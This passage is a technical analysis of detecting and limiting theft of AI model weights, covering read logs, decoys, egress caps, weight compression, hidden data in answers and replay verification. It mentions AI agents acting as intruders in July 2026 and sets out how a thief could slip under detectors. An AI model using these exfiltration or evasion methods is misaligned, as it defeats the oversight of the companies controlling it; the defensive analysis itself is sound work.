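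Extra reads are harder to detect when a server really is starting. The job requires a complete read of the file, so the map doesn't help, and the only evidence is that the server read slightly more than it needed. Suppose retries normally add about 10 percent of a file a day across the fleet, with a standard deviation of 3 percent. The intruder's 1 percent would raise that by a third of a standard deviation. With the settings used earlier, a CUSUM test would take about 54 days to detect the change, by which time the intruder would have copied more than half the model. The company could do much better by cancelling each job's credential as soon as the model has loaded and by finding out why its downloads fail so often.

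A thief can compress the weights to reduce outbound traffic, but must first read all of the original. Storage reads are therefore a better place to look than outbound traffic, unless the company has already made a compressed copy and left it somewhere.

### Copies, snapshots and converted versions

Companies back up their models, keep spare copies near servers in other regions, and make lower-precision versions that cost less to run. The matching software has to treat all of these as the same model, so that 1 percent read from a backup and another 1 percent read from the original count towards the same limit.

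An exact copy of the weights is easy to recognise by its checksum. A converted version has a different checksum and size, so only the record of the conversion job links it to the original. If a researcher converts the weights by hand, there may be no such record. One safeguard is to treat any large file written by a job that has read the weights as a copy of them until someone shows otherwise.

A snapshot duplicates a whole disk. The storage service copies the disk's blocks directly, so the log may not show a read of the weights file. Backup software has permission to read everything and does so on a schedule, which makes its identity attractive to an intruder. Defenders also need to match its reads against the backup plan and the size of the resulting backup. Some fleets fetch a model from central storage once and pass it from server to server, so the central log records one read for many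 copies.

A company can reduce the problem by limiting where weights can be copied. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its February 2026 risk report that its cloud policies block anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. It doesn't say how the policies recognise a file as weights.

### Logs that are off by default

All of this matching requires a record of who read which file, which a company may not have. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail, the logging system on Amazon's cloud service (AWS), does not record reads of individual files by default, and customers pay extra to log them. The default log covers actions such as creating or deleting a storage area. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* adds that the built-in event history also leaves out file reads. A company that switches on read logging after a suspected theft will have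 no CloudTrail record of earlier reads.

In its security guidance page *WKLD.07*, AWS tells customers to log reads for any storage that holds sensitive data. A single logging setting may not cover everything, because customers have to select ordinary storage, the faster "directory" storage and disk snapshots as separate resource types. CloudTrail could not record file reads from directory storage until July 2024, when AWS announced the change in *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events* (2024).

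Logging reads of the weights should be affordable. The 310,000 daily requests in the example are few compared with those from training jobs that read millions of small data files, and AWS lets customers save money by logging only certain files, actions or identities. But filtering out the serving fleet's own identity, which would save the most, would also hide an intruder who had taken over that identity. Hopper's filters at Dropbox had the same weakness.

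Platforms for training and storing models keep logs of their own, and these are uneven. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes three of them from his work at X-Force Red, an IBM team that tests companies' defences:

- On Amazon SageMaker, he looks for one identity at one network address that, within 24 hours, lists the available models, asks for details of one, checks the storage settings and reads a stored file. The search found a theft that he had staged using a data scientist's account.
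- On Azure ML, Microsoft's platform, his search for altered models joins storage reads and writes to records of who looked up a model. It joins them by subscription and resource group, labels that a whole team may share.
- On MLflow, an open-source registry, administrators have to add logging options when they start the server to get a proper record of requests. The record then includes searches for models and downloads of their files.

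These searches are useful for catching an intruder who explores a platform and downloads a model on the same day, but they are poorly suited to slow theft. In the example of 1 percent a night, the SageMaker search might match on the first night, when the intruder looked the model up, but probably not on the other 99. It would never match an intruder who took over a serving identity and already knew the file's location. The searches can also raise false alarms, because data scientists list models and then download one in their normal work. Hawkins gives no false-alarm rate.

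In *Abusing AI infrastructure*, Mooney says AI systems often launch without adequate logging or access controls. Her employer, Datadog, sells monitoring software, but Hawkins's description of MLflow suggests that her claim is true of at least some systems.

Even a complete log is of limited use if a thousand servers share one service identity, as OpenAI's agents shared a credential for the package store. The network address may then be the only clue to which server read the file. Giving each server or job its own identity solves this but creates many more identities to manage and revoke.

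Research clusters and laptops are the largest gap for matching, because the work there is unplanned. A researcher may load a model ten times in an afternoon to debug an experiment, with no deployment record to account for it. The practical choices are to make researchers submit jobs with a stated purpose or to keep the full weights off these machines. Anthropic says in the February 2026 report that only devices it manages and has approved can log in to systems that contain weights. That should keep out outsiders' laptops, but it doesn't show what an approved researcher is doing.

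### Alarms that need only one event

Other checks don't need a matching job record, and they work at any volume because a single event is enough.

A permission alarm fires the first time an identity uses a right it has held for some time. If a program that collects error reports was accidentally given read access to the weights two years ago and first reads them tonight, somebody should investigate. This resembles the rule the US State Department used to find the forged mail tokens. The alarm misses misuse of an identity that reads the weights every day, and it fires on harmless activity whenever a team launches something new. Companies can avoid many of these alarms, and some of the risk, by removing permissions that nobody has used for a few months.

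A login alarm fires when a person opens a session on an inference server. In a well-run fleet, engineers replace a broken server instead of repairing it by hand, so such sessions should be rare, and each should have an open repair ticket. The alarm misses an intruder who gets in through a flaw in the serving software, since that doesn't involve a login. It also can't distinguish an engineer who only fixes a fault from one who also copies something before logging out.

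Refused requests are also good evidence of an intrusion. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report, its systems reject operations on sensitive resources that come from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials, and privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The company presents these measures as ways to make stolen credentials useless. A refusal could also reveal that a credential was stolen, because a valid one used from the wrong network is hard to explain innocently. An intruder working from a machine inside the approved network would not be refused.

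Decoys are files or credentials planted for intruders to find. A company might store a large file with a plausible model name that no job ever loads, or leave a key on a server that looks valid but only sets off an alarm when used. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use either, so any access should indicate an intrusion. However, backup programs and inventory scanners access everything, so the company has to exempt them or teach its analysts to recognise them.

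How well decoys work depends on how much the intruder knows. If a store holds 20 models, 5 of which are decoys, an intruder who opens three at random has about a 60 percent chance of opening at least one decoy. An intruder who has read the deployment records will know which model is in use and open only that one, and an employee who works with the models will not be fooled. Decoy credentials seem more promising against intruders who collect every secret they can find, as the agents inside Hugging Face did in July 2026. A decoy key on one of the first production servers might have exposed them that afternoon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the security measures it introduced with the model Claude Opus 4, says in one sentence that decoys help the company identify threats, but doesn't say whether any decoy has caught anybody.

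### Inside GPU memory

Matching can't detect an intruder who copies the weights from a running server's memory, so defenders want an alarm whenever an unfamiliar process reads the GPU. This is feasible because the operating system tracks which programs have the GPU open, and an inference server should run only a few. The alarm fails if the intruder's code runs inside the serving program.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, demonstrated this with a small language model. The serving program imported a malicious library, which changed some of the model's weights in GPU memory. The model then gave a different answer to the same question. The file on disk had not changed, no new process had started, and the library had opened no extra files, so there was nothing unusual for tools that monitor processes, files and network connections to detect. The only trace was an additional batch of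 GPU operations.

Their company, Stealthium, sells a sensor that links each GPU operation to the line of code that requested it, and reports that the sensor detected the attack. This was one staged attack on a small model, and Stealthium has a commercial interest in the result. The attack also altered weights rather than stealing them. Theft would also require moving the data out of the GPU, which should leave more evidence.

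A defender could try to measure that movement. The data a GPU returns for an ordinary answer is tiny compared with a terabyte of weights, so a large transfer from GPU memory to the server's main memory should stand out. But some serving software also moves cached data from long conversations out of the GPU in bulk to make room for other users. The company would have to predict the volume of these transfers from the requests being served, and a slow thief could stay within the prediction's margin of error. The unexplained-bytes map would not help, because it relies on a log of exactly which parts of a file someone read, and servers don't normally keep such a log for GPU memory.

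Confidential computing would protect the weights in memory more directly. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of whether confidential computing could cover the whole life of a model among its candidate security projects, according to its *Previous goals*. It chose two other projects that spring, a prototype of a highly isolated working environment and a way to verify that answers come from the right weights.

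### Approval by a second person

Servers read the weights as part of recorded deployments, but people read them for many reasons. Two-person approval creates a record that software can match to each human read. In Anthropic's version, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

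Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights is mainly a way to prevent theft, since an intruder who takes over one account can't reach the weights with it alone. It also makes detection easier. Anthropic says it reduces the activity its monitoring has to cover, because few people have access at any moment. Any human read without a current approval raises an alarm, as does a read of a different model, or from a different machine, than the approver agreed to.

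Approval by a second person helps only if that person reviews requests carefully. Someone who approves five requests a day from trusted colleagues will probably stop reading the justifications, and people do each other favours, as the colleague who scanned Linwei Ding's badge did. A company could test its approvers by occasionally sending requests they ought to refuse and counting how many they approve. Approval also doesn't cover service identities, which start servers at all hours without it, or protect against an intruder who takes over an employee's session after a request is approved.

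### Insiders whose job includes access

An employee who needs the weights for legitimate work can steal them and still pass every check described so far. The read has a job record, the permission is in regular use, the session has a ticket, and a colleague approved the request, which gave a true reason. The theft happens afterwards, when the employee uses the same data for something else.

Anthropic acknowledges this limit. The security standard it applied in 2025 covers "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who include anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. The standard therefore left out the people best placed to steal a model. Several of the company's controls must still make such a theft harder, but it did not claim to be well protected against one.

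The post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* questions whether Anthropic is protected against espionage teams at the cloud companies that host its models. A host's staff may have physical access to the machines, and the host may also run the logging service that Anthropic's monitoring depends on. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, partners must have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval by several people. Whether these controls are enough depends on how Anthropic checks them, which outsiders can't see.

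Detecting misuse by a trusted insider requires comparing what they did with what they said they would do. If an engineer gets approval to test a model on a certain cluster, software can check that the test ran, that it read only that model, and that no large file appeared anywhere else. This works better when the engineer never receives the model file and instead submits a job that runs on a machine they can't log in to. Such a system is slower and more annoying to use, and some research needs direct access to the weights.

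Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal that, by 1 January 2027, the company will keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether employees or AI systems. Including AI systems seems sensible after the July 2026 incident, in which the intruders were a company's own agents. The goal implies that the records were still incomplete when Anthropic last updated the roadmap in October 2026.

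*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of that month, reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters. This monitoring apparently concerns how staff use AI models rather than who reads the weights, but an insider would have the best opportunity to read them on the sensitive clusters.

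The same August report disclosed an incident of unauthorized access to Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. As in most of the recorded intrusions, someone outside the company noticed first, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of receiving the tip in April 2026. Nobody took any weights.

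These descriptions of Anthropic's controls all come from Anthropic. The company mentions outside audits and staged attacks, but gives no false-alarm rates, detection delays or counts of attacks caught for its monitoring of weight access. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may organise access quite differently, so Anthropic's practice is not a guide to the whole industry.

Public evidence about insiders will probably remain limited, partly for good reasons. Anthropic withheld part of its February 2026 description of two-person approval on safety grounds, and a detailed list of what a company watches for would help the employees it monitors avoid detection. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers send their indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence, and leave them out of public summaries. A regulator could then compare companies,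 which no outsider can do now.

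## Limiting outbound data and the time this buys

An intruder or insider who gets past every check on reading the weights still has to move them out of the data centre. A 100-gigabit-per-second link, a common size for data centres, could carry out a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds, too fast for any security team to respond. If a device on that link limits outbound data to one terabyte a day, the theft takes at least a day, even if the intruder controls every server behind the device.

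An outbound limit, also called an egress limit, caps how much data can leave a system in a given period. A company sets it just above the amount its customers need, so nobody notices it on a normal day. Unlike a detector, it doesn't have to recognise an intruder to work. It guarantees that a theft takes a minimum amount of time, but somebody still has to notice and respond within that time to stop the theft.

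### From a 2024 proposal to a draft standard

The idea of limiting outbound data became known in AI security through a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt. Roy Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, gives the example of a GPU whose only outbound wire can carry 100 GB a day. Even an attacker with full control of the GPU can't take more than that each day. But the company can't set the cap below what its customers need. Greenblatt proposed compressing customers' text before it crosses the wire, because text compresses better than weights do.

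Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*) that it was limiting outbound data. It called the limits "preliminary" and published no figures for them. At that stage, the limits served partly to detect theft, since Anthropic's systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested it. The company expected to lower the limits enough to make theft before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise "significantly compromised" its systems. It also reported that setting the limits required it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection and response.

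The most demanding version so far is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft from the task force that Thiergart co-leads. It adds guidance to SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", a control in the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. The guidance requires the weights and every system that reads them to be in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single building. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave the enclave, even if nobody detects an exfiltration attempt.

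The hardware matters because an intruder with administrator rights, which OpenAI's agents had in July 2026, can change a software setting.

The draft leaves each organisation to set the cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. It also states that the control assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where this is false, the organisation needs a different control. The assumption is easier to satisfy in the draft's setting than at a public chatbot company, because the enclave sits inside a wider network with no outside connection and its main users are the laboratory's own researchers and AI systems. The draft suggests ways to save bandwidth, such as moving programs that use a lot of data into the enclave and removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave.

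Strict caps also hinder legitimate work, because anything too large for the link has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible, and they speculate about exchanging training updates once a day by drive.

### How long a theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple formula for the duration of a theft. They assume that the intruder already has the decrypted weights on an inference server, and that the defender inspects outgoing traffic closely enough that stolen data has to hide inside ordinary answers. The intruder collects those answers through fake accounts. Then:

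theft time in days = compressed size of the model / (data sent to each user per day × attacker's accounts × usable share)

The usable share is the fraction of each answer that can carry hidden data. The team's example is a 1.8-trillion-parameter model that takes up 3.6 TB. They assume that the service has 100 million daily users, that the attacker controls at most 200,000 of them, and that the usable share is at most a tenth. The table shows the formula's results at those upper limits, first for the full model and then for a copy compressed 32-fold.

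| What an average user receives each day | Data per user | Full model | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Those and 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Those and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

In the text-only case, the thief removes about 600 MB a day, or 0.02 percent of the roughly 3 TB that the whole service sends. The inspection slows this thief by forcing the data into answers, while the cap on total traffic has hardly any effect. Without the inspection, an intruder could use all the capacity that the cap allows and remove the 3.6 TB in a little over a day. The cap therefore sets the minimum time a theft takes, and the defender's other measures can only lengthen it.

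The chance that the thief finishes undetected is (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days. If p is 1 percent, a theft that takes 200 days succeeds 13 percent of the time. Compressing the model 16-fold shortens the theft to 12.5 days and raises its chance of success to 88 percent.

Brown and colleagues use a p of 0.1 percent, which they describe as highly situational. At that value, even the 200-day theft succeeds 82 percent of the time, so buying time helps only a company whose detectors work reasonably well.

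The formula also treats p as fixed whatever the thief does, a simplification that Brown and colleagues acknowledge. This implies that a thief should always go as fast as possible, because doubling the number of accounts halves the duration without raising the risk on any day. That can't be right in general. If the daily risk instead rose in proportion to the amount leaked that day, the overall risk would depend almost entirely on the total amount leaked. Compression would help the thief in both cases.

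### Compressing the text and compressing the weights

The company can lower the cap on outbound data by compressing its customers' text, but a thief can also compress the weights to reduce the amount of data to move.

Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. If the company caps outbound data at the level of its customers' traffic, stealing the model would take one day. If it can compress the text to a tenth of its size, it can lower the cap to 100 GB a day, which is slower than many home internet connections, and the theft would take ten days.

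The compression uses a small language model to predict each next token. The better the prediction, the fewer bits the token needs. A token predicted with 50 percent probability takes one bit, and a token predicted with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. A second copy of the small model, on the other side of the cap, reverses the process and recovers the exact text. This copy can sit outside because the small model doesn't need to be secret.

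Rinberg and four colleagues tested this on two large collections of real chatbot conversations. An ordinary small model reduced the text to 18 percent of its size, and versions specialised by topic reduced it to 9 percent. The figure was 10 percent when software chose the specialised version from the user's question alone. For comparison, the common compression program gzip reduces text such as Wikipedia to about 33 percent of its size.

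Compressing the output further means giving up the exact wording. When the researchers asked a model to rewrite its answers to maths and coding problems as briefly as possible and then compressed the result, it shrank to about 3 percent of the original size. In their most extreme method, a weak model drafts an answer, asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it and then revises the draft, so only ten bits count towards the cap. If this always worked, Rinberg's terabyte would take 250 days to steal. But of the problems that the weak model had got wrong and the strong model could help with, the method fixed only 23 to 72 percent on easier test sets and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production.

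Brown and colleagues report compressing weights about 16-fold, which would reduce the amount of data a thief has to send out. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those versions have to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training, which costs much less than training a model from scratch.

The main evidence comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Compression reduced it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, so the exact ratio is closer to 14. After repair training, its score on a standard multiple-choice test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. Random weights given the same training scored at chance, so the repair had not simply retaught the model what it knew.

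With outbound data capped at 100 GB a day, 16-fold compression cuts the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from ten days to 15 hours. This assumes the model is stored at 16 bits per parameter. If it is stored at 8 bits, the terabyte contains twice as many parameters, and stealing a copy compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter takes about a day and a half. If it is stored at 4 bits, stealing a copy compressed to the same level takes about three days.

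| What the company does to the text | Cap per day | Time to take 1 TB of weights | Time if the thief compresses them 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Compresses it without loss | 100 GB | 10 days | 15 hours |
| Uses ten yes-or-no questions, if they always worked | 4 GB | 250 days | 16 days |

The evidence for 16-fold compression of a leading model is thin. Brown and colleagues got much worse results with a 7-billion-parameter model. Its test score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though they gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They also found that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model could be compressed 160-fold with little numerical error, which suggests that large models may compress better. But they didn't test whether the compressed model still worked, and a small average error in the weights doesn't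 guarantee that it would.

A defender should probably plan for the small file anyway, as RAND advised, because compression research can only improve the thief's position.

Making the weights harder to compress has not helped much so far. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the compressed file grew by only 3 to 10 percent. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. The mark survived a short period of further training, but they didn't test it against attempts to remove it. A company that later found a stolen copy could use the mark to learn which server it came from, though the mark wouldn't slow the theft.

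Rinberg's estimate of 1 TB of text a day is also shaky. It starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At two bytes per token, Rinberg arrives at 500 GB, but the correct product is 2 TB, and the rest of the calculation would then give OpenAI 4 TB a day. Rinberg also assumes that half of the tokens are output. A commenter on the post puts output at about a tenth, which would reduce the total to 0.8 TB a day. The same commenter thinks that a large data centre now sends 1 to 10 TB of text a day and that leading models are 1 to 10 TB in size. Across those ranges, copying out a model under a cap, without any compression, would take between 2.4 hours and ten days.

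### Bytes sent and bytes billed

A cap forces the company to measure its outgoing data exactly, which makes it easier to compare the bytes sent with the bytes the billed tokens should have produced. The SL5 draft lists this kind of bandwidth accounting among the measures that should accompany the hardware limit.

Suppose customers' compressed answers come to 100 GB a day and the cap is 110 GB. Network overhead and status reports add 2 GB, which varies by about 0.2 GB from day to day. A thief who sends out 1 GB a day raises the traffic beyond the customers' answers by five times its usual variation, so a simple threshold alarm would almost certainly fire on the first day. The thief would need about two months to steal even the 16-fold compressed copy of the weights. If the company watched only total traffic, which might vary by 5 GB a day, even a CUSUM test would take months to detect the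 same leak.

For this to work, the company has to count the text it bills for on the customers' side of the cap, because an intruder who controls the inference server can make it report any number of tokens but can't easily change what customers received.

The accounts will balance, however, if the stolen data is inside answers that somebody paid for. Brown and colleagues' attacker steals data this way, and catching it requires checking the answers' content, such as with a replay check.

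In the example, only 8 GB a day of the cap is free, so copying 62.5 GB without customers noticing takes about eight days. A thief who used the whole cap would finish in less than 14 hours, but every customer's answers would stop. The commenter on Rinberg's post asked whether somebody wouldn't notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and somebody surely would within minutes. The worst case is therefore less severe than the 14-hour figure suggests, provided that the people who notice the outage suspect a theft and can cut the link.

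The recorded intrusions give some idea of how fast that might happen. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the agents five and a half hours after the alarm. At 110 GB a day, a thief would have moved 25 GB in that time, or 40 percent of the compressed copy. The agents at Hugging Face were in its production systems for about 58 hours, long enough to move the whole copy four times at that rate.

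### Recording everything that crosses the uplink

A company can compare bytes sent with bytes billed only if it can trust both records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published at Oxford in April 2026, propose a device that would make the record of traffic very hard to falsify. They designed it for international agreements on AI, under which an outside auditor would want to know that a data centre had done no undeclared work. It would sit on the uplink, the connection between the data centre and the outside world, and work as follows:

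1. All traffic passes through the device at a point where the outer encryption is off, so that it can read the contents.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry hidden messages, such as port numbers and padding, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no signal.
3. It computes a hash of the contents, a checksum that is very hard to forge, and sends only the hashes to the auditor.
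4. The data centre's operator stores the full traffic. The auditor can later demand any part of it, and a secure facility checks that part against the hash and re-runs the computation that supposedly produced it.

The operator and the auditor don't trust each other, so the system is designed so that neither has to rely on the other's chips. Passive splitters in the optical fibre give each side its own copy of the signal, and both sides contribute to the random numbers that the device writes into packets.

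A company worried about intruders could also use the same record to check whether somebody had altered the gateway log to hide a transfer, because the altered log would no longer match the hashes. The device would complement a cap on outbound data but couldn't replace one, because it records traffic without restricting how much leaves, and nobody would discover a mismatch until they looked for it.

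Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical uplink carries 100,000. However, other researchers have built hardware that rewrites packets at full speed.

Their estimate of what could still leak shows that a very busy cluster depends heavily on other defences. They consider 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, which is about 138 TB of text a day at around four bytes per token. If outbound data were capped just above that level, an attacker could steal a one-terabyte model in about ten minutes. If replay checks limit the hidden data to a tenth of a bit per token, the leak falls to 40 megabits per second and the same theft takes a little over two days. Both times assume that the cluster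 runs at full capacity and that the attacker controls every answer.

### Peaks, video, extra sites and small files

Traffic varies over the day, so a rate limit has to allow for the busiest hour. If that hour carries twice the average traffic, half of the allowed capacity is unused over the day. With 100 GB of daily traffic, a thief could send out the 62.5 GB copy in the quiet hours of one or two nights without delaying any answers. A second limit on the daily total would cut the spare capacity to a few gigabytes, but operators would have to raise it whenever a product launch doubled the traffic. An intruder who learned how to request an increase could defeat the limit, so raising it should probably require two people.

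The format of the traffic can matter more than the amount of text. Chatbots usually send answers one token at a time so that users can start reading at once, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the packaging around each token takes about 200 bytes. A terabyte of text then becomes roughly 50 TB of traffic. A cap on the outer link would have to allow all of that, and an attacker could extract a one-terabyte model in half an hour. The cap is much better placed next to the inference servers, with the packaging added outside it.

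Outbound data is harder to limit for speech and video, as the theft-time table shows. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model from the image and sound generators, so that only text has to leave the server holding the most valuable weights. This works when a separate program turns the text into speech. If one model produces the sound or video directly, the server holding its weights needs a high-bandwidth outbound connection.

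Most large companies serve a model from several sites. If ten sites share 1 TB of daily text, each can be capped at 100 GB a day, and an intruder in one site needs ten days to take a 1 TB weight file. An intruder in all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in a day, so the company should add up unexplained bytes across its sites. The company also has to send each new version of the model from the training site to the others, and this legitimate transfer contains the same data the cap is meant to hold back. Moving the weights on encrypted drives is slow, but it means the company doesn't have to raise the cap for every release.

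Any cap high enough for normal use still lets small files out quickly. Companies often adapt a public model to a private purpose with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In Rinberg's example, a team that sends out 1 GB a day could lose a 100 MB adapter in 2.4 hours, or in a day if it compressed its text to a tenth of its size. On the larger service, with a cap of 100 GB a day, stealing the adapter would take under 90 seconds. The company's smaller language models are nearly as exposed. They are cheap to run, so customers tend to use them heavily, and the cap must be high enough to allow that traffic even though the model files are small.

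Even the uplink device would let out enough data to leak passwords and keys. According to Cankaya and colleagues, someone in control of the cluster could send about 1,000 bits a day through the device by faking hardware failures partway through certain answers. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take millions of years, but sending three or four encryption keys would take about a day.

An outbound limit also does not stop an intruder who runs their own queries on the servers instead of stealing the weights.

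## Checking served answers by replaying them

A limit on outbound data has to leave room for customers' answers, so an intruder who controls an inference server can try to hide stolen data in those answers. For example, where "large" and "big" work equally well, the intruder can use the choice between them to send a little information to an accomplice posing as a customer, and the answer still reads normally.

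The company can know the question, model and random numbers behind every answer, so it can rerun a request on a trusted machine and see whether an uncompromised server would have produced the same words. A replay check, or inference verification, does this for a random sample of answers.

In published tests, replay checks limited how much data an intruder could hide in served answers, so a theft would take at least 60 times as long, and over 200 times as long with ordinary prompts. The checks need a log that the intruder can't alter, and they offer little protection for passwords and keys.

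### Perplexity filters

An earlier proposal, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024), uses a small language model to score all outgoing data for perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Ordinary English is fairly predictable and scores low. Weights written out as text would probably score high, and the company would block or flag them.

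According to the post, such a filter could make many mistakes without doing much harm. If 100 MB of flagged text still got out each day, a thief would need 20,000 days to take a 2 TB model. That limit seems tighter for a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day, because 100 MB is only 0.01 percent of its traffic.

The larger problem is that text can read naturally and still carry hidden data, as Rinberg and colleagues point out. Average predictability is also easy to manipulate. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tried to detect whether a provider was running a cheaper, less precise version of a model than it claimed. When they adjusted the less precise model's randomness to bring its average predictability back to normal, the accuracy of a detector based on that average fell almost to chance, while their replay-based detector remained accurate.

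Most questions have many plausible answers, so a plausible answer proves little. A replay check compares the served answer with the one the server should have sent.

### From random seed to token

The check has four steps:

1. The gateway logs every question and answer, together with the model version, the settings and the random seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a secret random sample of the logged answers.
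3. It runs the approved model on each one and works out which token the seed should have produced at every position.
4. Software compares these tokens with the ones the customer received and passes any significant differences to the security team.

Step 3 works because the "random" choice of each token follows a fixed recipe. The model first gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Popular serving software such as vLLM then uses the Gumbel-Max method, which adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

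chosen token = the token i with the largest value of l(i) + T × g(i)

Here l(i) is the token's score, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the answer is. The random number g(i) equals −ln(−ln u), where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. With this formula, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

Suppose T is 1 and the model is choosing between three words.

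| Word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| large | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| huge | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

"Large" wins by 0.4, although the model gave "big" a slightly higher probability. The seed fixes all three random numbers, so the verification server can regenerate them, and "large" should win again. If the customer received "big", the position counts as a mismatch.

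### Why honest answers sometimes differ

Honest servers produce mismatches too, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

GPUs keep more digits, but they add up very long lists of numbers, and the order in which they add them depends on the chip type, the software and how many users' requests the server is handling at that moment. Mixture-of-experts models can magnify the rounding differences because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny change in a score may select a different one.

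Rinberg and colleagues measured how much answers vary by sending one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed. The next token was always the same at about 95 percent of the points in the answers, and at most of the others it was one of two tokens. When they repeated the experiment with a small model on their own machine, the next token was the same at 99.8 percent of points, so most of the variation probably came from running a large, busy service.

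A company could remove the noise by no longer grouping users' requests, but its servers would then handle far less traffic, according to Gond, Kamath and colleagues in *LLM-42*. It could instead rewrite the GPU programs so that group size doesn't affect the result, but that takes engineering work and slows every request.

Most defenders will therefore have to tolerate some benign mismatches. The gap between the two leading totals helps identify them. In the example, "large" led by 0.4, which is too much for a rounding error of a few thousandths to reverse. If it had led by 0.001, a mismatch would mean very little.

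### One pass through the model

Replaying an answer by generating it again stops working as a check after the first benign mismatch. If one server outputs "on" where the other outputs "beside", the two are then completing different sentences, and nearly everything after that word may differ.

The verification server takes the question and the served answer as a single text. At each position, it computes which token should come next, given the tokens the customer actually received, so one mismatch doesn't affect the positions after it.

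Replaying an answer also takes less GPU time than generating it. When a model generates an answer, it has to finish each token before starting the next. During a replay all the tokens already exist, so the model can process them together in one forward pass, as it does with a user's prompt. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that GPUs typically handle 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second this way.

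### What replay can distinguish from noise

Karvonen and colleagues tested how well replay separates real problems from rounding noise. For each of three models, they generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups. They scored each served token by how far its total fell below that of the token that should have won. Over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier, and where they differed, there were typically only two or three candidates.

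After 300 tokens, less than one long answer, the method could almost perfectly identify a model whose weights had been cut from 16 bits to 4. Subtler faults took a few thousand tokens to detect, because a slightly faulty server still chooses the right token more than 95 percent of the time.

The results were weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, when honest traffic came from two types of GPU. The standard score no longer reliably detected the smallest faults, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. One alternative serving program differed so much from the reference that the researchers excluded it from their main definition of honest behaviour. Detection was strong for all three models when provider and verifier used the same chips and software. A company that wants a sensitive check should therefore buy verification hardware that matches its serving fleet.

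Karvonen and colleagues also developed a faster method that compares summaries of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to catch the same 4-bit model. But a match shows only that the right model processed the text. An intruder could write any text and run the model over it to produce a matching summary, so the method is not much use for detecting data hidden in the choice of words.

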